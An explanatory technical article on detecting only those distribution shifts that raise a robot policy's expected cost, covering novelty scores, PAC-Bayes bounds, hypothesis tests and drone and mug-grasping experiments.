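# Task-driven out-of-distribution detection: flagging only the shifts that harm a robot policy's performance

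## When a distribution shift matters to a robot policy

A robot policy is a rule, today usually a neural network, that maps a robot's observations to its actions. The surroundings in which engineers train a policy never exactly match those in which the robot later works. The furniture or lighting may differ, or a window may be open. Out-of-distribution detection methods raise an alarm when a model's inputs stop resembling its training data, but many such differences are harmless. A task-driven detector raises an alarm only when the difference makes the policy perform worse.

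Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that nobody has settled on a precise definition of "out-of-distribution", so the vocabulary needs some care. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, supply a workable one, along with a good example: a small drone that has to fly through a field of obstacles using a depth camera, which records distances and not colours. The environment is everything outside the robot that affects one run, so it takes in the positions of the obstacles and also any wind. The policy receives a depth image of 50 by 50 pixels and chooses among pre-recorded manoeuvres. After the run, the closest approach to an obstacle fixes the cost, a number from 0 to 1:

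cost = max(0, 1 − d/r)

Here d is the smallest distance the depth sensor recorded, and r is a radius the designer picks. With r at 500 mm, the cost is 1 for a collision, 0.5 for a smallest distance of 250 mm, and 0 for 500 mm or more. For a pass-or-fail task such as grasping a mug, the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

The robot's environments are drawn from a distribution D. We can't write D down, but we can sample from it by running the robot. The expected cost C(π; D) is the average cost of a fixed policy π over environments drawn from D. If the cost is 1 for failure and 0 for success, the expected cost is the probability of failure.

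### What ordinary novelty scores measure

Most out-of-distribution detectors reduce an input to a single number, a novelty score, and raise an alarm when the number crosses a threshold. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, examine two popular families. Scores in one family come from the network's output. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a step that turns raw outputs into probabilities over the possible labels, and the maximum softmax probability is just the largest of them:

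s(x) = maximum over k of p(k | x)

A low value counts as a sign that the input x is unfamiliar. The drone's policy has the same form but assigns probabilities to manoeuvres instead of labels, so its score is the probability of the top-ranked manoeuvre.

The other family works on features, the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. To compute the Mahalanobis distance, one fits a bell-shaped cloud to the training features of each class and measures how far the new input's features z lie from the nearest centre m(k), scaled by the spread Σ of the clouds:

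s(x) = − minimum over k of (z − m(k))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m(k))

Neither formula includes the policy's cost, so these scores raise alarms over harmless changes. Suppose the drone faces two gaps of equal width. The softmax splits its probability between them, the maximum drops to about a half, and the detector raises an alarm, even though the drone could use either gap. Li and colleagues identify the same problem in classifiers, where detectors treat uncertainty about the correct label as evidence that the input came from a different distribution.

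The scores can also miss novelty. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. Training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

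It is often unclear what a perfect novelty detector should flag. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test images step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Nothing in the images shows at which step they left the training distribution. They propose detecting when the model's output is wrong instead, which they call out-of-model-scope detection.

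### The task-driven definition

Farid and colleagues make the corresponding move for robots. Let D be the training distribution and D′ the deployment distribution. A shift from D to D′ counts only if

C(π; D′) > C(π; D)

that is, only if the policy's expected cost goes up. If it stays the same or falls, the new environments count as within distribution, however strange they look. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, add a tolerance ε for predictive models in general, so that a shift is harmful when the expected loss rises by more than ε and benign otherwise. Some tolerance seems sensible for robots too. Almost any change of surroundings will move the expected cost by a sliver, and under the strict inequality a rise of 0.0001 already qualifies.

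Under this definition, whether a shift matters depends on the policy. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes an imitation-learning example in which a robot learns a task from human demonstrations on tables of slightly varying colour. A policy trained in the standard way fails when the table colour changes a lot. A second policy is trained so that its internal features do not reflect the drift in colour, so the new table colour does not change them. If those features still suffice for the task, the colour change harms only the first policy.

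Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the cost function, sometimes on a single constant in it. For example, a new building might reduce the drone's typical closest approach from 600 mm to 400 mm. If the designer set r, the clearance below which the drone is penalized, to 500 mm, the typical cost rises from 0 to 0.2 and the shift is harmful. If r is 300 mm, the typical cost of the same flights stays at 0 and the shift is harmless.

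A task-driven detector should not flag shifts that make the task easier, such as a room with fewer obstacles, even if the depth images are unlike anything in training. Ordinary scores often flag these shifts. Farid and colleagues found, for example, that maximum softmax probability also raised alarms on easier obstacle fields.

Damage that the cost function omits cannot count as harm under this definition. The drone's depth sensor has a 120-degree field of view, and the cost uses only distances inside it. A gust that pushes the drone sideways into a pillar outside that view could leave the recorded cost at zero, and no detector built on that cost would respond. Averaging can also hide harm. Suppose the cost is 0.2 in every training environment, and at deployment it is 0.1 in 95% of environments and 1 in the other 5%, where the drone collides. The expected cost falls to 0.145, so the shift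 is harmless by the definition even though one flight in twenty now crashes. A designer who minds crashes more than near misses has to build that preference into the cost function, because the detector measures harm only through the cost.

### Four cases

Whether an input looks unusual and whether performance gets worse are separate matters, so there are four combinations.

| | Performance no worse | Performance worse |
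|---|---|---|
| Input looks unusual | New wall colours | Denser obstacles |
| Input looks familiar | No change | Wind that the first camera image does not show |

Depth images contain no colour, so a novelty detector needs another sensor to notice new wall colours. If the drone has a colour camera that feeds the detector while the policy still reads only depth, repainting the walls changes the detector's images but not the policy's input, as long as the paint doesn't affect the depth sensor. Any alarm the new colour triggers is therefore false. Denser obstacles change the depth images and also reduce the drone's clearance, so a novelty detector and a task-driven detector should both flag them.

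Two visual changes can affect the same policy very differently. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) altered the camera images of OpenVLA, a large policy that maps images and written instructions to robot actions, on simulated manipulation tasks. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the success rate from 57% to 17%, while rescaling the colour channels produced no failures in 100 runs. The first result is easier to believe than the second, which deserves some suspicion because the policy failed in 43 of 100 runs on unaltered images and it is hard to see why odd colours would prevent those failures.

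Wind can worsen a drone policy's performance, as Farid and colleagues found with a real drone and a fan, but it does not change the depth image taken before take-off. A detector that uses only that image, or only the policy's response to it, therefore cannot detect the wind. Later images in the same flight may look unfamiliar once the wind has pushed the drone off course, so whether the shift is visible depends on when the image is taken. A policy can also fail when there is no shift. If it fails in one training run out of ten, it will go on failing at that rate in a deployment that matches training perfectly.

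Novel inputs that do no harm and familiar inputs that cause errors are not rare. Guérin and colleagues divide inputs to image classifiers into the same four regions. They tested a perfect novelty detector, one given the true answer to whether each image came from the training source, on two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed entirely new classes, which the network cannot classify correctly, the detector still typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors fell on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were corrupted or adversarial versions of familiar ones, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

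Novelty scores are still useful because they are available before anything has gone wrong. The task-driven definition depends on costs, and there are none before the first run in a new place, which limits what anyone can conclude at that stage. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) keep novelty monitors alongside monitors of the model's own behaviour. They treat an unusual input as a threat, meaning something that could cause a failure but need not. Their application is finding the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

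### Population, run and moment

The definition above defines harm by the policy's average performance, but an operator may care about a single run or moment. People use "out-of-distribution" to describe a population of environments where the policy performs worse, a run that will fail, or a moment that is dangerous. A method that is right about one of these can be badly wrong about another.

If a policy fails in 10% of training runs and 30% of runs in a new building, its expected failure rate is higher throughout the new deployment, including during the 70% of runs that succeed. A perfect predictor of individual failures would raise no alarm in those successful runs. In the training rooms, it would raise an alarm in 10% of runs, and each would be a false alarm if the predictor were used to detect harmful shifts. Sinha and colleagues distinguish distributional shift, which concerns population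 statistics such as expected loss, from functional uncertainty, which concerns how far one can trust a model's individual predictions.

At the level of a single moment, a perception error may not affect performance. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a delivery drone's vision system might miss a distant, unfamiliar bird or a nearby tree, but only missing the tree is likely to matter in the next second. A low warning rate per time step can also mean several warnings per run. Mahato and Ren set a warning threshold at the 95th percentile of their monitor's scores on unaltered images. Their best monitor was in a warning state for only 2.63% of time steps, but this came to 3.32 separate warnings per run, even on the runs used to set the threshold.

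Successive camera frames cannot count as independent observations the way runs in freshly sampled environments can. Sinha and colleagues note that a vehicle will probably meet one kind of weather on any given trip, even if its perception model was trained on shuffled images from many trips. A thousand frames from one foggy flight therefore count as closer to one observation than to a thousand when judging a population.

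### Statistical tools

The false positive rate is how often a detector raises an alarm when there is no harm, and the false negative rate is how often it raises no alarm when there is harm. Farid and colleagues use "false negative" more narrowly. Their detector can also output "unknown", and they count a false negative only when it labels harmful environments as within distribution. A detector with a low false negative rate in their sense may therefore still output "unknown" in many harmful environments.

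A p-value is the probability, if no harmful shift has occurred, of an average cost at least as high as the one the robot has just incurred. If the detector raises an alarm only when the p-value is at or below a level α chosen beforehand, its false positive rate is at most α. The p-value is not the probability that the environments are harmless, and a large one may only mean that the robot has made too few runs to reveal a harmful shift.

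To compute or bound a p-value one has to know how far an average can stray by luck. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that needs very few assumptions. For n independent runs from one distribution, with costs between 0 and 1 and expected cost μ,

P(average cost − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Suppose the expected cost in training is 0.1 and the drone averages 0.5 over ten new runs. Then t is 0.4 and the limit is exp(−3.2), about 0.04, which is low enough for an alarm at the 5% level. The same average over five runs gives 0.20, which is too high. Smaller increases take many more runs to detect. An excess of 0.05 above μ needs about 600 runs to reach the 5% level. The inequality is also loose. If the ten costs were plain passes and failures, the exact probability of five or more failures at a 10% failure rate would be about 0.0016, roughly twenty-five times smaller than Hoeffding's limit. Podkopaev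 and Ramdas note that the bound requires more data than necessary when costs vary little, and that newer bounds which adapt to the variance detect harm sooner. The test also requires the number of runs to be fixed in advance and μ to be known. In practice, engineers have only an estimate of the training cost, so they need an upper limit on it.

The conformal quantile rule sets a threshold for a score without any model of how the scores behave. Take n past runs that went well, give each one a score (the highest alarm score during the run, for instance), and sort the scores from low to high. The threshold is the score in position

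k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and α at 10%, k is 46. If the new run is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 runs is equally likely, its score is equally likely to land at any of the n + 1 ranks, and it exceeds the threshold with probability at most α. For a 5% rate one needs at least 19 past runs, since with fewer k is larger than n and no such score exists.

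This limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many failures the threshold will catch. Even the limit on false alarms may fail under a harmless shift, which a task-driven detector is meant to ignore. Mahato and Ren decline to call their percentile threshold a safety guarantee, because correlation in time or a changed deployment distribution may break exchangeability. A harmless shift also changes the distribution, so in the repainted room every flight may succeed while the scores rise above all those in the calibration set. The threshold then no longer limits how often the alarm goes off.

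## Bounding a policy's expected cost with PAC-Bayes theory

A task-driven detector compares a policy's costs in a new place with its expected cost in training, C(π; D), which isn't known exactly. The average cost over the training environments is usually too low an estimate, because the training procedure picked the policy for doing well in those environments. Suppose an engineer tries 1,000 policies in 20 environments, and every policy has a true failure rate of 20%. Each policy has a 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, chance of succeeding in all 20, so if the policies fail independently, about a dozen will have a perfect record by luck. If the engineer keeps one of these, its training cost will be zero despite its true failure rate of 20%.

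A detector that uses zero as its baseline will raise false alarms. If the policy fails in 8 of its next 40 runs, as expected, Hoeffding's inequality gives a p-value of about 0.04, and the detector reports a harmful shift even though the environments have not changed. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") uses the training runs to compute a safer baseline, an upper limit that C(π; D) is very unlikely to exceed.

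### Prior, posterior and penalty

PAC-Bayes theory works with probability distributions over policies. Before looking at any training environments, the designer chooses a prior P₀. For example, P₀ might give equal probability to each of 50 hand-designed controllers, or put a bell curve around each weight of a neural network. The designer then runs policies in m training environments and chooses a posterior P, which shifts probability towards policies that did well. P need not come from Bayes' rule, and the bound still holds if P₀ is a poor choice, although it will be looser.

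The bound includes a penalty for how far the posterior has moved. Its usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖P₀) = sum over policies of P(π) ln(P(π)/P₀(π))

This is 0 if the posterior equals the prior. If the posterior puts all its probability on one of 50 equally likely controllers, it is ln 50, about 3.9. The penalty grows with the number of controllers because a designer who picks from a larger set is more likely to pick one that performed well by chance.

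Write C(π; S) for the average cost of π over the m training environments S. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those environments,

average of C(π; D) over P ≤ average of C(π; S) over P + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)]

The inequality holds for every posterior at once, so the designer can train by searching for the P that makes the right-hand side smallest.

Researchers developed PAC-Bayes theory for supervised learning, where a model predicts labels. Majumdar and Goldstein applied it to robot control at the 2018 Conference on Robot Learning, and *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) extended it to neural-network grasping and a real drone. Both replace the labelled example with an environment, the prediction with a complete run of the policy, and the loss with the cost of that run. The proof then carries over unchanged. It requires environments drawn independently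 from D and costs between 0 and 1, but the designer doesn't need to know D. The designer must be able to run any candidate policy in every training environment, which usually requires a simulator.

Their simplest test used a simulated ground vehicle that steers among 20 to 40 cylinders using 20 distance readings. The cost was 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the prior gave equal weight to 50 controllers, and δ was 0.01. They separately estimated the true cost using 100,000 environments.

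| Training environments | PAC-Bayes bound | Estimated true cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.178 | 0.087 |
| 500 | 0.135 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.083 |

The policy hardly improves from the top row to the bottom. Nearly all the benefit of the extra environments goes into the bound.

Majumdar and colleagues used 1,000 simulated environments to certify an 88.6% success rate for a drone policy, and the real drone then succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a policy with a true success rate of 75% would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The certificate also applies only to the simulated distribution.

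They also derived a bound for deployment distributions whose KL divergence from D is at most a stated number B. In their example, the obstacles were larger at deployment and B was 0.0819. With 5,000 training environments, the bound was 0.197 and the true cost was about 0.082. Detection is still useful because someone has to know B in advance to use this bound, and the divergence does not depend on the task. A wall colour that never occurs in training makes the divergence infinite, even for a policy whose input does not include colour.

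### A bound for one policy

The standard bound limits an average over policies, so it is an awkward baseline for a robot that runs one fixed network. Suppose nine in ten networks under P have an expected cost of 0.05 and the rest have 0.95. The average is 0.14, but the robot's network may be one of those with an expected cost of 0.95. Farid and colleagues also object on practical grounds that estimating the posterior average in new environments requires running many sampled policies there, while a deployed robot gets one run per environment. An operator could make the costs a fair sample of the average by drawing a fresh network before every run, but the test would then assess the whole distribution of networks instead of the single network the operator wants to know about.

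They therefore use a derandomised bound, which they take from Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*. The designer trains P, draws a single policy π from it and keeps that policy. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the training environments and the draw of π,

C(π; D) ≤ C(π; S) + √R

R = (D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m/(δ/2)³)) / (2m)

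D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2 (it has nothing to do with the distribution D):

D₂(P‖P₀) = ln( average over P₀ of (P(π)/P₀(π))² )

Like KL, D₂ is zero when the posterior equals the prior. The square gives extra weight to policies that are much more likely under the posterior than under the prior. If both are bell curves of the same width, D₂ is the squared distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, which is twice the KL divergence. D₂ is infinite if the posterior's variance for any weight reaches twice the prior's, so Farid and colleagues push such variances back below that limit during training.

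The term 2√m comes from a limit on the difference between the average training cost and the true cost, which holds only with at least 8 environments. The cube comes from the proof by Viallard and colleagues, which splits the permitted error δ into two halves, one for an unlucky training set and one for an unlucky draw of the policy. The second half enters squared. The standard bound has δ where this one has (δ/2)³, so the derandomised bound has a larger penalty. With 500 environments, δ at 0.01 and no divergence, the penalty is 0.14 instead of 0.09.

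Training must also produce the same posterior every time it is run on the same data, because the bound covers only the posterior that the procedure produces, not every posterior the designer might have chosen. Farid and colleagues meet this condition by fixing the random seed.

*On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) describes an alternative bound by Rivasplata and colleagues that replaces the D₂ penalty with ln(P(π)/P₀(π)) for the drawn policy alone. Viallard and colleagues expect this bound to be tighter in theory, but in their experiments its penalty varied so much between draws that it was harder to minimise, and their own bound gave better results.

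The matching lower bound takes one line. If the cost lies between 0 and 1, so does 1 minus the cost, and the theorem applies to that too:

1 − C(π; D) ≤ 1 − C(π; S) + √R

Rearranging gives C(π; D) ≥ C(π; S) − √R. The detector uses the upper bound to test for harm and the lower bound to test whether new environments are no worse than training. The lower bound is often useless for a good policy because the cost is already known to be at least zero. With 500 environments, any training cost below 0.14 makes the bound negative.

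### What the formula gives

With δ = 0.01 and D₂ = 0, the most favourable case, m = 500 gives a logarithm of 19.7, R = 0.0197 and √R = 0.14. For m = 10,000, √R is 0.033. Training moves the posterior, which increases D₂ and so √R. In the mug-grasping study, Farid and colleagues trained only a distribution over ten numbers that feed into a network with fixed weights. Moving the centre of each by one standard deviation would make D₂ equal to 10 and, for m = 500, raise √R from 0.14 to 0.17. With thousands of trainable weights, √R could easily be much larger, which is why a good prior is important.

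Yet Farid and colleagues report a bound of 0.1 for 500 mugs at δ = 0.01. The formula cannot produce that number, since the training cost is never negative and √R is at least 0.14. The probable explanation is in the appendix, where the proof passes through a tighter inequality on its way to the square root:

kl(C(π; S)‖C(π; D)) ≤ (D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m/(δ/2)³)) / m

Here kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. Solving the inequality numerically gives the largest C(π; D) it allows. With 500 mugs, no divergence and no training failures, this bound is 0.039. It would be 0.1 with about 14 failures in 500 and no divergence, or with no failures and a divergence of about 33.

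Majumdar and colleagues say they train with the square-root form and report the tighter one. Farid and colleagues may have done the same, but they do not say so, so the discrepancy remains unexplained. Their use of an earlier study's posterior as the starting point for training can't explain it, because D₂ is nonnegative for any starting point. If they used the tighter form, the guarantee is unaffected, because both forms hold with the same probability.

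The conference version of the study, Farid, Veer and Majumdar's *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021), bounds the drone's expected cost at 0.222, with δ = 0.01 and the penalized clearance r set to 300 mm. The later version estimates the true expected cost at 0.149 from 50,000 held-out simulated environments. It does not state r for that estimate, so the two numbers may belong to slightly different cost functions. If the cost functions match, the bound is about 0.07 above the true cost, and the detector cannot detect harm within that gap. For example, a shift that raises the expected cost from 0.149 to 0.2 is harmful by the definition, but as the drone makes more runs, their average cost will converge to 0.2, which is below the bound.

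### Holding out runs instead

A simpler way to get a baseline is to set some environments aside, train without them, and run the finished policy once in each. Since the policy is fixed before these n runs, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. With probability at least 1 − δ,

C(π; D) ≤ held-out average + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

This works for any black-box policy, including a large pretrained network with no specified prior. At δ = 0.01, the margins compare as follows.

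| Environments | Smallest possible √R | Hoeffding margin, all held out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.307 | 0.152 |
| 500 | 0.140 | 0.068 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.048 |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 0.015 |

Even in the best case for PAC-Bayes, the held-out margin is about half as large. Farid and colleagues checked their drone bound of 0.222 on 50,000 environments, where the average cost was 0.149. Those environments alone would be enough to certify an expected cost of at most 0.156.

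PAC-Bayes computes its bound from the training runs, whereas a held-out test needs separate runs, so a fair comparison fixes the total. With 500 mugs in total, holding out 117 gives a margin of 0.14, the same as the smallest possible √R, and leaves 383 for training. The tighter form doesn't change this, since 117 held-out successes without a failure also give a bound of 0.039. PAC-Bayes therefore gives the better baseline only if the posterior stays close to the prior and losing roughly a quarter of the training set would make the policy noticeably worse.

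PAC-Bayes is worth using when each environment is a real object that someone had to find or build and every additional one improves the policy, because then there are no runs to spare for a held-out test. The penalty also discourages overfitting during training, whatever bound the designer reports. But the drone study does not look like a case of scarce data. Farid and colleagues used 10,000 simulated environments to train the prior and another 10,000 to train the posterior, and a simulator can always generate more. Training the prior on separate data is legitimate, and it helps because a posterior that begins near a good policy need not move far, but it uses up environments that could have gone into a held-out test. PAC-Bayes doesn't help with very small samples either. With ten environments, √R is at least 0.94, so the bound is almost uninformative.

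For pass-or-fail tasks an engineer can replace Hoeffding's inequality with an exact calculation. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies one to black-box policies trained by reinforcement learning, using the Clopper–Pearson limit, which comes straight from the binomial distribution. If the policy succeeds in all n runs, its failure rate is at most

1 − δ^(1/n)

with confidence 1 − δ. Forty-five runs without a failure certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, where Hoeffding's inequality would give only 16%. A single failure raises the requirement to 77 runs, and the number grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches 5%. *CORE-RL* suggests adding runs only while certification still looks feasible. This saves effort, but an engineer who recomputes an ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit after every batch and stops at the first good result will certify bad policies too often. Checking repeatedly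 calls for a sequential test.

Even 45 runs is a lot on a physical robot. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which studies robots that learn from rewards assigned by a video-and-language model, typically tests a policy with 20 simulated runs or 10 real ones per task. Ten successes in ten runs show only that the failure rate is below 21%, at 90% confidence. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) scores partial progress instead of pass or fail to get more information from each run, and reports needing up to 70% fewer runs than standard fixed-size methods. Its tests rank two policies rather than bound the cost of one. Still, the graded scores separated the policies faster than pass-or-fail scores did, which is a reason to prefer a graded cost like the drone's where the task allows it.

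## Testing whether costs in new environments break the bound

Once there is an upper bound on the expected cost in training, the robot runs its fixed policy once in each of n new environments, and the detector compares the average of the n costs with the bound. Farid and colleagues presented this method at the 2021 Conference on Robot Learning and published a longer version in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2025, with Divyanshu Pachisia as an additional author.

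An average cost above the bound is weak evidence on its own. If the bound is 0.1 and the first new run fails, the average cost is 1, but a policy with a 10% failure rate, which is within the bound, will also fail its first run one time in ten. The detector has to account for both the size of the excess and the number of runs.

### Two formulas for one test

Let c be the average cost over the n new runs and U the PAC-Bayes upper bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The first detector computes the excess

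τ = max(c − U, 0)

and uses it to limit the p-value:

p ≤ exp(−2nτ²)

The test raises an alarm if the right-hand side is at or below the chosen level α. To see why this works, suppose the shift is harmless. The expected cost in the new environments is no higher than in training, so it is at most U if the bound holds. An average cost that exceeds U by τ must then exceed its own expected value by at least τ, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of that. The argument doesn't apply if the bound fails, which happens with probability at most δ.

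The second detector puts a lower limit on how much the expected cost has risen:

ΔC = c − U − √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n))

The square-root term comes from Hoeffding's inequality and accounts for chance variation in the new runs. With probability at least 1 − δ′, the expected cost in the new environments is at least c minus this term. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost in training is at most U. Both bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′, and subtracting the second from the first shows that the expected cost has risen by at least ΔC. The detector raises an alarm if ΔC is positive.

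Farid and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary and report that they perform similarly. This is because ΔC is positive exactly when exp(−2nτ²) is below δ′, so the two detectors raise the same alarms when δ′ equals α. They differ slightly in the experiments because the researchers divide up the permitted error differently for each. The first detector uses α = 0.05 and doesn't count δ, while the second sets δ + δ′ to 0.05, which leaves δ′ = 0.04 for the new runs when δ is 0.01. With a bound of 0.1 and ten runs, the first raises an alarm at five failures, while the second needs six because its ΔC at five is −0.001.

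ΔC is still worth computing because it measures the size of the harm. If nine of ten runs fail against a bound of 0.1, ΔC is about 0.40, so an operator learns that the failure rate has risen by at least 40 percentage points. A p-value can't be read this way because it combines the size of the harm with the number of runs. Farid and colleagues checked this lower limit in simulation, where they could estimate the true difference in expected cost by brute force. At a nominal confidence of 90%, the limit held more than 90% of the time.

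### Worse, not worse or unknown

The conference version limits false alarms only, and leaves the false negative rate as an open question. The journal version adds a second test that uses the lower bound on the training cost, L. This test starts from the opposite assumption, that the new environments are worse, and limits the probability of an average as low as the one observed:

p ≤ exp(−2n × max(L − c, 0)²)

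If this is small enough, the detector labels the new environments as within distribution, meaning no worse than training. If the first test raises an alarm, it labels them as worse. Otherwise it outputs "unknown". The two tests can't both succeed, since c would have to be both above U and below L.

The detector outputs "unknown" for a wide range of average costs. With ten runs and 5% levels, it can output "worse" only if c is at least 0.39 above U, and "not worse" only if c is at least 0.39 below L. For a good policy, L is too close to zero for c to fall that far below it. The drone's expected cost in training is about 0.149, and a valid L cannot be higher than that. Even if L were exactly 0.149, the detector would need 68 runs, all with zero cost, before it could output "not worse".

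Farid and colleagues got the detector to output "not worse" reliably by enlarging the clearance below which the drone incurs a cost, which made the task harder and raised the training cost. When the expected cost at deployment was 0.6 below the training cost, the detector labelled over 95% of the datasets as within distribution. But a cost can fall by 0.6 only if it started at 0.6 or higher, so this answer is mostly limited to policies that did badly in training.

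A better statistical test would not remove the "unknown" answers near the boundary. Suppose a shift raises the expected cost very slightly. The detector may output "not worse" at most 5% of the time, because that answer would be wrong. It may also output "worse" only about 5% of the time, because the new environments are nearly indistinguishable from environments with no rise in cost, where "worse" would be a false alarm. It must therefore output "unknown" for at least about 90% of datasets. More runs narrow the range of shifts for which this is true but never eliminate it.

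The designer can get fewer "unknown" answers by accepting more errors. Farid and colleagues raised δ′ in steps from 0.24 to 0.54 while keeping δ at 0.01. With ten runs, this reduces the allowance for luck from 0.27 to 0.18, but it also raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 25% to 55%, which is too weak to be of much use.

### How many failures an alarm takes

In a pass-or-fail task with a bound of 0.1 and α at 0.05, one failure in one run gives an upper limit of 0.20 on the p-value, which is too high to raise an alarm. Two failures in two runs lower the limit to exp(−3.24), or 0.039, so two runs are enough for the detector to raise an alarm if the policy has stopped working altogether.

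Milder harm takes far more runs to detect. The table shows how many runs it takes to raise an alarm if the average cost over those runs equals the new failure rate.

| New failure rate | Runs | Failures needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 38 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 30 |
| 0.15 | 600 | 90 |

At a failure rate of 0.3, 38 runs produce between 11 and 12 failures on average. Eleven failures are just too few, with a limit of 0.065, but twelve are enough, with a limit of 0.029. Halving the distance τ between the new failure rate and the bound quadruples the number of runs needed, because the formula uses τ squared.

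These counts are optimistic, since the robot's observed failure rate will fall below the true rate in the new environment about half the time. With a true failure rate of 0.3, the chance of 12 or more failures in 38 runs is 48%. An operator who wants an 80% chance of detection needs about 65 runs for a failure rate of 0.3 and about 245 for a rate of 0.2.

The last column of the table is more troubling. The test detects a total breakdown after two failures, but it takes thirty to detect a doubling of the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.2. Half of those thirty would have happened anyway at the old rate, but the operator has to accept all of them before the test gives a result. That is tolerable if each failure is a dropped mug, but if each is a crashed drone, a sensible operator will ground the drone well before the thirtieth crash, without waiting for the test.

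Using Hoeffding's inequality makes the test need more runs than necessary. When each run either passes or fails, one can compute the exact binomial probability instead. If the true failure rate is 0.1, the chance of eight or more failures in 38 runs is 0.032, so an exact test at the 5% level raises an alarm at eight failures, while the Hoeffding version needs twelve. At a failure rate of 0.3, the exact test raises the chance of detection from 48% to 92% with the same number of runs and the same limit on false alarms. Hoeffding's inequality also covers graded costs like the drone's, but the exact test seems plainly better for the grasping task, which has only passes and failures.

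The operator must also choose n before the test, without knowing how bad the harm will be. A two-run test catches a rise in the failure rate to 0.3 only 9% of the time, because both runs must fail. A 150-run test would let a completely broken policy fail 150 times before anyone looked at the result.

### Mugs and bowls

In Farid and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated robot arm grasps mugs. An overhead camera provides a depth image, and the policy chooses one position and one angle for the gripper. The cost is 0 if the arm lifts the mug by 10 cm without the gripper's palm touching it, and 1 otherwise. The researchers trained the policy on 500 mugs and obtained the bound of 0.1.

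In the next test, bowls replaced the mugs. The detectors raised an alarm after four bowls in simulation and after three on a physical arm, and raised none for new mugs from the training distribution. Four is about what the formula predicts for a policy that fails on most bowls, since three failures in four runs give a limit of 0.034. These counts come from checking the detector's output as the runs accumulate, but the guarantee covers a number of runs fixed in advance. The difference hardly matters for a change this drastic, but it could be important for a milder one.

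The second grasping experiment varied the harm gradually. During training, the mugs stood within a square 10 cm wide. Farid and colleagues widened the square in steps of 10 cm up to 60 cm and drew 20 datasets of ten runs at each width. Both detectors' scores rose steadily with the true increase in expected cost. For the tests on the physical arm, the researchers left out the widest square because it extended beyond the camera's view.

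The widening squares test the idea better than the bowls do. Any image-based detector should notice that a bowl is not a mug, whereas the wider squares change only the objects' positions. The aim there is to learn how well the policy handles the new positions, and the detector's scores track this directly.

### Obstacle fields in simulation

For the drone, Farid and colleagues compared their detectors with two novelty scores, maximum softmax probability and MaxLogit. MaxLogit uses the network's largest raw output before the softmax step. Each detector received ten environments at a time, and the novelty scores were averaged over the ten. The researchers set the novelty thresholds to give 5% false alarms on the training environments, then varied the number of obstacles and the width of the gaps, with 2,000 datasets for each setting.

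The task-driven detectors raised alarms only on the harder obstacle fields, while the novelty scores raised alarms on the easier ones too. The novelty scores also exceeded their 5% false positive rate on fresh environments from the training distribution. This is likely because the network had already learned from the environments used to set the thresholds, so its outputs on them were not typical of its outputs on new ones.

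One setting tests a harmless shift. The training fields had nine obstacles and always at least one gap wide enough to fly through. The new fields had four obstacles in random places, and the drone's expected cost fell by only 0.02. In the conference version, maximum softmax probability raised an alarm on 95.7% of these datasets and MaxLogit on 50.9%. In the later version, they did so on 100% and 98.6%. The task-driven detectors raised an alarm on 0.1%.

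That 0.1% is impressive, but it is partly due to how rarely the detector raises any alarm. With the drone's bound of 0.222 and ten runs, the average cost has to reach 0.61 before the p-value detector raises an alarm, which is about four times the drone's expected cost in training. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors are conservative for moderate shifts, and the novelty scores raised alarms more often when the cost increased only slightly. Those extra alarms are less useful than they seem, though, because the same scores raise alarms at similar rates when nothing is wrong.

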